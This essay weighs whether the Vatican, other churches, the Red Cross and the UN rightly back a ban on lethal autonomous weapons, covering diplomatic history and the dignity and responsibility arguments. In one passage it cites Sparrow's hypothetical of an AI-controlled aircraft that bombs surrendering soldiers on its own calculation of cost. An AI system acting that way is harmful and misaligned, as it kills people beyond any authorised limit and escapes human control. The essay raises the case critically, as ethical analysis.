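# Do religious and moral authorities rightly support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons?

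## What do the Vatican and other authorities want banned?

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations call the ones that can kill lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them killer robots. Governments have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014 but have not opened negotiations on a treaty, and the latest attempt to do so failed in November 2026. The Holy See, the governing authority of the Catholic Church, takes part in UN diplomacy much as a state does and has been among the most persistent critics of these weapons. Other churches, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have made similar appeals.

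Most of these authorities would forbid some autonomous weapons and limit the rest, and the Holy See has asked for different things in different years. Newspapers tend to report all of this as a call for a "ban", which is only loosely true. Whether the authorities are right depends a good deal on which weapons they mean.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The Catholic Spirit, in *Vatican official*, quotes a Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon as one that performs two "critical functions" without human intervention. It selects a target, which includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and it attacks that target. Such a weapon need not contain artificial intelligence (AI). The land mine was the earliest example.

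Someone still decides to deploy such a weapon, but the ICRC warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users will probably not know who or what it will hit, or when and where.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, even if its crew is on another continent, because a person watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside it, because an officer has to approve each strike. In practice, both distinctions can be unclear. An officer who spends only a few seconds on each recommendation has a veto but little real chance to use it. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, who has traced the Vatican's interventions up to 2019, notes in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Holy See counts even some supervised weapons as autonomous, namely those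 that act too fast for the supervisor to react.

The category ranges from weapons that intercept missiles to weapons that seek out and attack people. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor would be too slow. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, the Jesuit humanitarian worker Owuamanam (2026) cites a 2020 case in Libya, where a loitering munition (a small drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into) reportedly attacked retreating fighters without a human authorising the strike. The UN experts who first described the episode left it unclear whether the munition chose its own targets and whether it killed anyone, so calling it the first autonomous killing goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

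The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s to which governments have added protocols on particular weapons, including land mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. The CCW builds on international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight, regardless of who started the war. Two of that law's duties come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military gain.

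The other recurring term, meaningful human control, has no agreed legal definition. Roughly, it means that a person understands and influences an attack enough to decide on it and answer for it. The Holy See proposed a demanding version in a 2016 working paper, summarised by Mauri. A human supervisor must at least be able to call off the particular sortie, the operator must know well every course of action open to the machine, and the environment must be "perfectly circumscribed and known". Hardly any land battlefield would meet that last condition, though the open sea around a warship might come close.

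### How the Holy See came to ask for a prohibition

The Spanish-language Catholic site InfoVaticana, in *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), says the Vatican has demanded a prohibition for more than a decade. That is about right, but the demand took shape gradually. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, did not ask for a ban when he addressed the CCW parties on 14 November 2013. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) distinguished autonomous weapons from drones and spent most of the speech on drones, discussing civilian deaths, populations living in fear of strikes, and burnout among operators. He doubted that pre-programmed autonomous systems could make moral judgments over life and death, urged "great caution" about any trend toward more automated warfare, and backed the chairman's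 plan to start talks.

When those talks began six months later, the archbishop was blunter. Asking whether well-programmed machines could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death, Tomasi (2014) said "the answer is no" in *Archbishop Tomasi: address to UN weapons convention*. He allowed that engineers might one day build an "ethical governor", a program that keeps a weapon technically within the rules of distinction and proportionality. But he argued on grounds of dignity that even this would not be enough, because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the killing. His practical worries were that nobody could properly be held accountable for a violation, that smaller states and armed groups would copy what larger states had developed, and that governments would find it politically easier to go to war if they risked none of their own soldiers. Tomasi still did not use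 the word "ban", but he cited the protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before those weapons had spread, as an example of the early action he had in mind.

The Holy See used the word "prohibition" soon afterwards, in the title of its 2016 working paper, "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". On 22 November 2018 Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, asked the CCW parties to make "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", as Catholic News Agency reported in *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). He made no exception for defensive systems and did not suggest that states regulate some of these weapons instead of banning them. This is the closest the Holy See's diplomats have come to asking for a total ban. Mauri cites a campaigners' count that listed the Holy See among 30 states calling for a prohibition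 by October 2019.

The Holy See made a more detailed request in December 2021, when it submitted another working paper for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (Holy See, 2024). *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) reports that its envoy, Monsignor John Putzer, asked the conference for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent" human supervision of weapons. He said adequate supervision keeps the use of a weapon within ethical principles and humanitarian law. Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the point of reference even where no specific legal rule exists. Consistent supervision ensures that a weapon can never contradict the main purpose a human authority has set for it. Putzer called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument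 and, in the meantime, a moratorium, or agreed pause, on developing and using LAWS. He also proposed an international organisation for AI, through which all states could share the technology for peaceful ends.

The Vatican has kept asking for the moratorium ever since. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, its foreign minister, called for it at the UN General Assembly in September 2023, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). The National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* reports that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero repeated the call in August 2024. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that the Vatican did so again in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva forum that includes all the nuclear powers.

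The Holy See's wording on the treaty itself has been less consistent. In one statement to the UN, it supported Guterres's call for an instrument by 2026 against lethal systems "that function without human control or oversight". In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) backed an instrument "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", without that qualification. The narrower wording would leave a weapon with a competent human supervisor legal, while under the broader wording, what is banned would depend on how the treaty defines LAWS.

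### What Francis and Leo XIV have taught

Pope Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to artificial intelligence (Vatican, 2023). He called research on LAWS "a cause for grave ethical concern" and wrote that such systems can never be morally responsible subjects. He concluded that people must keep "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapons. He also appealed for a binding international treaty on AI "in its many forms", but that appeal does not single out weapons.

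He went further on 14 June 2024, when he addressed the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies. In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) distinguished a choice from a decision. He said a machine can make a technical choice among several possibilities, using set criteria or statistical inference, but a decision calls for something more like practical wisdom, which only people are capable of. He asked governments to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use", starting with a concrete commitment to greater human control. He added that no machine should ever "choose to take the life of a human being".

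The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a long note on artificial and human intelligence issued on 28 January, mostly repeats what Francis had already said. In its passage on war, part of which Aleteia (2026) reprints, the Vatican accepts that AI's analytical abilities could help nations seek peace. It then restates Francis's complaint that remote control has led to a "cold and detached approach" to war, and his call to ban the use of LAWS.

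Leo XIV, elected in 2025, discussed the subject at greater length in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026 (Leo XIV, 2026). He argues in paragraph 197 that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" because they are easy to deploy, and that this violates the principle of force as a last resort in legitimate self-defence. He says the use of AI in war must therefore meet "the most rigorous ethical constraints". In paragraph 199 he says that a generic appeal to ethics is not enough, and sets out three criteria.

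The first criterion is personal responsibility. People are tempted to disown a decision to strike when it is automated or opaque, so the chain of responsibility must be identifiable and verifiable, and it must include those who design and train a system as well as those who authorise and use it. The second is time for moral judgment. AI speeds decisions up, and Leo writes that speed and efficiency should never be the supreme motive when the decision is irreversible. The last is the protection of civilians. Those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants, and Leo holds that any technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold of conflict.

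From these criteria he derives, in paragraph 200, three requirements that he calls non-negotiable:

1. Investigators must be able to retrace and reconstruct how decisions came about in every system used in war, so that blame does not collapse into "the machine".
2. The decision to use lethal force cannot pass to "opaque or automated processes" and must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".
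3. States need a shared framework, at the international level too, to curb the technological arms race and to protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

Leo states a moral prohibition in these paragraphs, but he does not use the word "ban" or name a treaty on autonomous weapons. He later urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move toward banning LAWS, as *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reported on his statement of 30 October 2026. His requirements also cover much more than LAWS. The first applies to every system used in war, and software that only recommends targets would seem to break the second if the officers approving its output cannot follow how it works.

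These texts do not all bind Catholics equally. The Second Vatican Council taught in 1964 that the faithful owe the pope's authentic teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will even when he is not defining a dogma. It told them to judge how much weight he intends by the kind of document, how often he repeats a doctrine, and his manner of speaking. An encyclical ranks near the top. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) calls it an "authoritative pastoral letter", which is fair if "authoritative" is not taken to mean infallible. Two Vatican departments issued "Antiqua et Nova" with Francis's approval, and it shares in his teaching authority at a lower rank. A World Day of Peace message or a speech to heads of government carries less weight still, although repetition adds some, and both popes have repeated the central claim several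 times. Position papers in Geneva are diplomatic documents and do not by themselves oblige Catholics to believe anything.

Each text also combines a moral principle with a judgment about the best way to uphold it. The USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare* quotes Leo's teaching that nobody may entrust lethal decisions to a machine. A Catholic officer could accept that teaching and still think a CCW protocol is the wrong way to uphold it.

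### The position paper of 19 November 2026

The Holy See's fullest recent statement of what it wants from governments is the paper it submitted to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, dated 19 November 2026, the day before the conference closed. Much of the reasoning comes from the encyclical. According to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), the Vatican writes that AI has made war "faster and more impersonal", that machines can only calculate, and that moral judgment involves conscience and recognising others as people. InfoVaticana adds that the Holy See believes distinction and proportionality themselves require human virtues that no machine can exercise, and that it revives its 2021 idea of an international AI organisation. The paper does not address the debate over just war that Leo had stirred up in the encyclical.

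The Holy See wants states to negotiate a legally binding agreement and, while they do so, to observe a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes its call for "a clear and specific prohibition" on weapons that target human beings and on those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana reads the proposal as having two stages, with a pause on all LAWS now and later a treaty that prohibits those two classes and regulates the rest.

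On that reading, the Holy See no longer asks for the total ban that Jurkovič seemed to want in 2018. But the second class is still broad. Under the proportionality rule, an attacker may cause civilian deaths that he foresees, provided they are not excessive. The Holy See's phrase contains no such allowance, and it refers to human casualties, which would include soldiers. Taken literally, it might cover even some defensive guns, because their falling shells and debris could hit people. A treaty drafter would also need to define how likely a casualty must be before one can "expect" it, since the phrase alone leaves that unclear.

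### Other churches, the Red Cross and the UN

Religious leaders of several faiths signed a joint declaration in 2014 supporting a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they regarded as an affront to human dignity. Faith groups issued another interfaith statement in 2023. The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches that does not include the Catholic Church, has also called for a ban. In 2014 most campaigners were asking for one simple pre-emptive ban, but that had changed by 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) urged governments to seek a treaty of "prohibitions and regulations" that would preserve meaningful human control and ban outright the systems that target people.

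The Red Cross adopted much the same structure in 2021 and restated it for the 2026 conference. It says its aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". It wants states to prohibit those that pose an unacceptable risk of violating humanitarian law, including unpredictable weapons and those that target humans directly. States should restrict the rest by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Under these rules a navy could probably keep its Phalanx guns, with conditions, but a munition that searches for fighters on foot would be illegal. An autonomous weapon that looks for tanks is a harder case, because it targets an object but kills the crew. The Red Cross would apparently restrict it rather than prohibit it, because it does not target humans "directly". The Holy See's text lacks that word and might prohibit such a weapon. Owuamanam also argues for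 two tiers, with a treaty that prohibits weapons designed to target people and strictly limits the rest.

Guterres uses the strongest language of anyone here, but his formal requests are more measured. He has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" for years, and *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026) reports that he did so again in July 2026 while calling for a global ban. On 25 August 2026, he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their joint appeal from 2023. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously, and, as Silverman quotes them, asked states for "specific prohibitions and restrictions". The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the same phrase but then describes the 2023 appeal as a call "to ban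 autonomous weapon systems by 2026", which turns a proposal to prohibit some weapons and restrict others into a total ban. In a video address to the November conference, Guterres again asked for both, in the form of "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026).

| Request | Who has made it |
|---|---|
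| Prohibit the whole category | Holy See in 2018 (Catholic News Agency); the 2014 interfaith declaration; World Council of Churches |
| Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest | ICRC; Guterres and Spoljaric in their joint appeal (Silverman); Human Rights Watch; Holy See in November 2026 (InfoVaticana) |
| Moratorium until a treaty is in place | Holy See, from 2021 (Zengarini) to November 2026 (Catholic Culture) |

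## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person?

Many objections to autonomous weapons would no longer apply if engineers made the weapons accurate enough. Rosert and Sauer make this point in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* about the objection that such weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. Two objections would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon: that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the machine did.

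### Heyns's report and the argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the UN Human Rights Council's independent expert on unlawful killings, reported to the Council on these weapons in April 2013. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) supposed for the sake of argument that they could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average, then asked whether it might still be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", even when the targets are enemy fighters. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

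His main reason was that a human being has to make the decision to kill and bear the burden of each life lost. He observed that people let machines call the lines at sporting events but not judge court cases, and that courts are reluctant even to try a defendant who is absent. Human soldiers are capable of depravity, but some show more mercy than the rules demand. He worried that armies would lose this mercy, because a machine built to meet the minimum standard would never exceed it.

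In 2013 Heyns recommended a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. He wanted every state to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using these weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework, and he wanted a panel of experts to report within a year on what the framework should contain. He left open whether any use could be justified, since he put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to deploy the weapons for a specific purpose. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), a survey of the debate by the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, describes him as later opposing their use without meaningful human control, even if they obeyed the law better than people do. Some governments in the CCW talks have taken up his reasoning, according to the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

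Writers differ over the details, but most versions of the argument seem to need four steps:

1. It is wrong to kill a person unless someone weighs that person's life first.
2. A machine cannot weigh a life, because it cannot grasp what a life is worth or what its loss means.
3. When an autonomous weapon picks out a person and attacks, no human being weighs that person's life either.
4. The weapon therefore disposes of the person as if he or she were an object, which violates human dignity.

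The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that humanitarian law presupposes human combatants, and that they may not hand the decision to kill to a machine. As Sharkey explains his view, the rules of war differ from the rules of chess because someone has to interpret them. For instance, a civilian becomes a lawful target only if his actions cross a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and aim to help one side against the other.

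The Holy See concentrates on the second step, where it holds that moral judgment takes conscience as well as calculation. If so, better sensors and larger models will never make a machine capable of moral judgment. But the argument then rests on a view of the mind that not everybody shares.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have reached a similar position without theology. They argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules for a machine to follow, and that even a machine that did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, who might obey every order and law without caring about anyone those laws protect. An army may end up with a few such soldiers, but it would be wrong to recruit them as a matter of policy. They consider this a serious objection but, unlike Francis and Leo XIV, accept that a large enough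 moral gain could outweigh it.

### Shells, mines and frightened conscripts

If it is always wrong to kill without weighing the victim's life, then a good deal of ordinary warfare seems to be wrong, as well as the use of autonomous weapons. An artillery shell cannot weigh a life, a land mine kills whoever steps on it, and a frightened conscript who fires at a movement in a doorway has probably not weighed anything either.

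Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, opposes autonomous weapons but takes this objection seriously. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he notes that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away is unlikely to know whom it will kill, and that nobody picks out the victims of a mine. Jenkins and Purves go further in their response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They call the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory, and add that sending a machine is consistent with respect if soldiers doing the same job would be expected to kill more civilians. Their reply is significant because both men had argued against autonomous weapons on other grounds.

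Defenders of the dignity argument can answer each comparison. They can accept the one with mines. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow suspects that the comparison may make people more uncomfortable with familiar weapons rather than more relaxed about new ones. In the case of the shell, they can reply that a gunner chose where and when it would land. The conscript could have held his fire, and Sharkey describes a version of the argument that rests on this difference, since a person facing a machine has no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

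That reply changes the argument, however. It now requires only that someone capable of weighing the victim's life be in a position to spare it, not that anyone actually weigh it. This principle is more believable and also easier to satisfy, since an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can weigh lives too.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have struggled to say why being killed by a machine is morally different from being killed by a person. They suggest that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings. Attacking a soldier with an autonomous weapon would then violate a right that an enemy conscript's attack would not. But it is doubtful that soldiers have ever agreed to anything so specific, and many never agreed to fight at all.

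### Can the officer who launches the weapon do the weighing?

Sparrow builds his 2016 argument on a 1972 essay in which Thomas Nagel held that whatever we do to another person in war must be "aimed at him as a subject". Sparrow argues that if the robot is the killer, this relationship between people is missing, because nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die. But if the robot is only a tool, the relationship holds between the officer who launches it and the people it kills, much as it does with a missile. Although Sparrow opposes these weapons, he concedes that this is often the more plausible description.

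How much an officer can weigh a victim's life depends on the attack. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by a British campaign group, discusses attacks whose planners do not specify exactly when and where force will be used. Sensors gather data, and algorithms compare it with target profiles encoded beforehand. The officer weighs a profile, and the system determines who matches it. Suppose a commander releases a munition for ten minutes over a trench that her unit has watched all morning. She has weighed the lives there about as much as an artillery officer would. If the same munition circles a whole district for a day, she does not know whom it will strike, or whether that person will already be wounded or trying to surrender. The claim that no human weighs the victim's life is therefore true of some autonomous attacks and false of others. That supports strict limits on time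 and area, like those the Red Cross wants, more clearly than it supports a total ban.

The officer's part in the decision to kill could also shrink. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect Revisited* considers autonomous military operations as well as autonomous weapons. If software also planned the mission and chose which weapon to send where, it would be harder to identify anyone whose decision counted as weighing the value of a life.

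Sparrow concedes that the robot may be a tool, but he then argues that using some tools against people is insulting. Soldiers may not mutilate an enemy's corpse, although the dead man feels nothing, because doing so expresses contempt. Convention partly determines what counts as contempt, and Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. He considers this feeling reason enough to seek a treaty.

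Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had already answered, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), that conventions change. They observe that people no longer think artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face, and they expect robots to become ordinary too, as self-checkout machines have in supermarkets. The supermarket comparison is rather glib, but the point about artillery is good. Sparrow admits in a note that his argument will eventually lapse if armies adopt these weapons and the revulsion fades. The Holy See could hardly accept that, because in Catholic teaching a person's dignity does not depend on what other people have got used to.

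### Is "dignity" too vague?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticisms Sharkey sets out, complains that opponents of autonomous weapons use the word "dignity" far too freely. Some apply it to the whole human species, some use it for morality in general, and some use it only to express revulsion. He would restrict it to individuals and to a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means to other people's ends. On that reading, civilians have the strongest complaint because living under these weapons could cause them intense dread, whereas soldiers know what war involves and can sometimes opt out. But remotely piloted drones also cause dread, so Birnbacher denies that the machine's autonomy in itself violates anyone's dignity.

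Ariadna Pop, who wrote the Red Cross blog post, distinguishes two meanings of dignity. If dignity is the worth that comes from a person's ability to choose for himself, any force that harms this ability violates it, whoever or whatever applies the force. If dignity is a rank that every human holds, one could argue that being killed by something of lower rank is degrading. According to Sharkey, Pop finds that campaigners do not make this second argument and thinks they should stop using the word until people agree on what it means. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objects that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

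Campaigners can meet part of this criticism by not using the word "dignity". The first three steps above do not mention it, and someone who accepts them already has a reason to object to the weapon. But campaigners cannot use the word to cover a gap in those steps. Sharkey supports a ban and accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways. She finds this less convincing than the argument that machines lack the understanding to tell a fighter from a civilian, and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Rosert and Sauer give the opposite advice in their subtitle, "Put Human Dignity First". Their warning about accuracy explains why, since a campaign that depends on machines being bad at recognising civilians could lose its case if the software improves.

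### Who answers for the surrendering soldiers?

The second argument begins with a case from Sparrow (2007), *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft hits its intended target. The system may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, and Sparrow asks whom a court should charge when a machine does it.

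He thinks the justice of using the weapon depends on the answer. In his view, the least we owe our enemies is that someone take responsibility for killing them, and their families are entitled to know who it was and why. If a weapon typically makes this impossible, it is wrong to use it.

Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are to blame. They are if they were careless, but if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, then the army accepted the risk. Besides, a system that learns from experience will do things its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

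Armies would rather hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when a shell lands off target. Sparrow finds this fair enough if "autonomous" only means somewhat unpredictable. But these weapons are supposed to choose their own targets. If they really do, the officer's orders influence the outcome but don't determine it, and a court that convicted her would be punishing her for a decision she did not control.

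The machine cannot be held responsible either. We can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and on Sparrow's account punishment requires that it be able to suffer in a way that might move us to pity or remorse. No machine comes close to this. If engineers ever built one that could suffer in this way, it would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would put at risk a life that matters as much as the soldier's. Sparrow compares the weapons he has in mind to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot be held responsible themselves. An army can always blame the officer in command, but doing so is unjust to the officer.

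### What the critics say about blame

Simpson and Müller criticize the comparison with child soldiers, and they seem to be right. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. It is negligent to give a deadly task to someone who lacks the competence for it, and people are responsible for the results of their negligence. The same would be true of generals and ministers who sent out a machine that tended to bomb prisoners.

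For less independent machines they borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. A bridge has to withstand certain loads and floods. If it collapses under a load it should have carried, the builder or the inspector is to blame, and if an overweight lorry brings it down, the driver is. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame. With weapons, governments would have to set the required reliability, engineers meet it, and commanders stay within the approved conditions of use. Each would be to blame for the deaths their own failure caused.

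Some deaths would still be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller imagine a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They conclude that using it could be permissible, provided that it puts civilians at less risk than a wholly human force would and that the risk is as low as the technology allows. This leaves Sparrow's gap open, but they argue that such a gap is tolerable, as it is with bridges and medicines. They sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban".

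The law is less clear than this scheme. Heyns pointed out in 2013 that a commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if she knew or should have known about it in advance and failed to prevent it, or failed to punish it afterwards. A commander who cannot understand the software might avoid responsibility on that ground. Victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but they would have to sue from another country, often without money. Heyns also wrote that states could remedy these problems by assigning responsibility before each deployment, dividing it among several people, or requiring recording devices and a review of the footage whenever a weapon kills.

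Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A court would then have someone to summon, and that person would have a strong motive to be careful. Sparrow wanted someone who deserves the blame, and it is less clear that this person would. A volunteer who agrees to be punished for events he did not cause is still something of a scapegoat. He would deserve blame only if agreeing to the deployment was itself reckless, and Simpson and Müller's account of negligence already covers that case.

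Others doubt the argument's picture of the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes the unusual argument that military robots would have to respond to blame to be useful, which would make them possible culprits. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects both Sparrow's responsibility gap and the argument about right reasons, holding that they presuppose something incoherent. If the machine makes real decisions, it is hard to explain why it bears no responsibility for them, and if it doesn't, both the decisions and the blame belong to the people who built and deployed it.

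Sparrow himself had softened his position somewhat by 2016, when he wrote that the responsibility argument probably needs a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have. Leo XIV is closer to the critics on this point, since his demand for a verifiable chain of responsibility would make little sense if autonomy always broke the chain. His rule against handing lethal decisions to machines therefore has to rest on the argument about conscience.

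### Which weapons the arguments reach

The dignity argument, if sound, applies to weapons that attack people. Heyns (2017) sets aside force directed at objects because he is concerned with the rights to life and dignity. The argument does not apply to a Phalanx gun that shoots down an incoming missile, since this kills nobody. A weapon that finds and attacks tanks is harder to exempt, because tanks have crews, and it is not obvious why being inside armour should make their lives deserve less consideration.

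The responsibility argument depends on how independent a weapon is, not on what it targets. Sparrow's question arises as much when a munition mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier as when one attacks people on foot. He exempts the "fire and forget" missiles of his day, which he thought no different morally from other long-range weapons, and the same reasoning would probably exempt the Phalanx. But he also extends his worry to a fighter pilot who pulls the trigger himself while relying on software to tell friend from foe, a case that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Article 36 wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people, but it stresses that this would not be enough. If Sparrow were right about responsibility, one reason would be that weapons that target vehicles raise the same problem.

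## Could autonomous weapons make war less cruel, and would that justify them?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has received US Army funding, thinks robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If so, he argues, using them would save innocent lives and might even be a duty. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, an essay that builds on his work, argues that most supporters of a ban ignore this possibility. That is unfair to Heyns, who granted it for the sake of argument, but many campaigners do pass over it quickly.

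### Arkin's case against the human soldier

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons for his optimism. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can have it wait, move closer or let the enemy fire first when a soldier who hesitated might be killed. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of forcing new information to fit what one already believes, which Arkin thinks contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some crimes.

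Much of his evidence about people comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq, which the Army surgeon general's office published in 2006. These were some of the answers:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
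| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating noncombatants, 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and more than a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Troops who were very angry were about twice as likely to behave unethically, and those who had lost a team member also committed more violations.

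These figures are grim, but they do not measure how often soldiers kill people unlawfully. Sara Wood (2007), writing for the military's press service in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reported that "mistreating" meant stealing, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone. The acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had bad thoughts had not acted on them. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreatment, though she was right to distinguish opinions about torture from acts of torture.

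Another of Arkin's statistics weakens his case. He cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15% of the men interviewed in one Second World War study had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures, but if the figures are even roughly right, many people survived because soldiers were reluctant to shoot, and a robot would not hold back unless someone programmed it to.

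The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), like Arkin, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees the battlefield accurately and reasons well, and the Iraq survey suggests that he is right. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, are more worried about calm, systematic killing, which they connect with some of the worst episodes in history. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes revenge and recklessness, which come from soldiers in the field and which robots might be free of. But it also includes genocide, collective punishment and strategic advantage, which are often government policy. A government that had decided to terrorise a population could use machines that would carry out the policy without disgust.

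### How the "ethical governor" would check a strike

Arkin's laboratory designed an ethical governor of the kind that Tomasi mentioned in 2014. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. The name comes from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Before the governor lets any attack through, someone has to have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. It then makes four checks:

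1. The sensors classify the target, for example as a combatant, with a degree of certainty λ. If λ is below a threshold τ, which the army sets before the mission, the robot holds its fire and may try to get a better look.
2. The governor compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are the army's orders on when troops may fire. If even one prohibition applies, such as the one against hitting a target close to a cultural landmark, it blocks the attack.
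3. It checks whether the rules of engagement oblige the robot to fire. If they do not, it blocks the attack, even if the attack would be legal.
4. It searches for the weapon and firing position that would stop the target with the least damage to anyone else. If the damage would still be too great for the target's military importance, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable it does not fire.

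In this sense the robot could refuse an order. If a target surrendered or was wounded, the governor would block the attack, unlike the aircraft in Sparrow's example, and alert friendly troops to take a prisoner. The third check is stricter than the law, which permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not require it.

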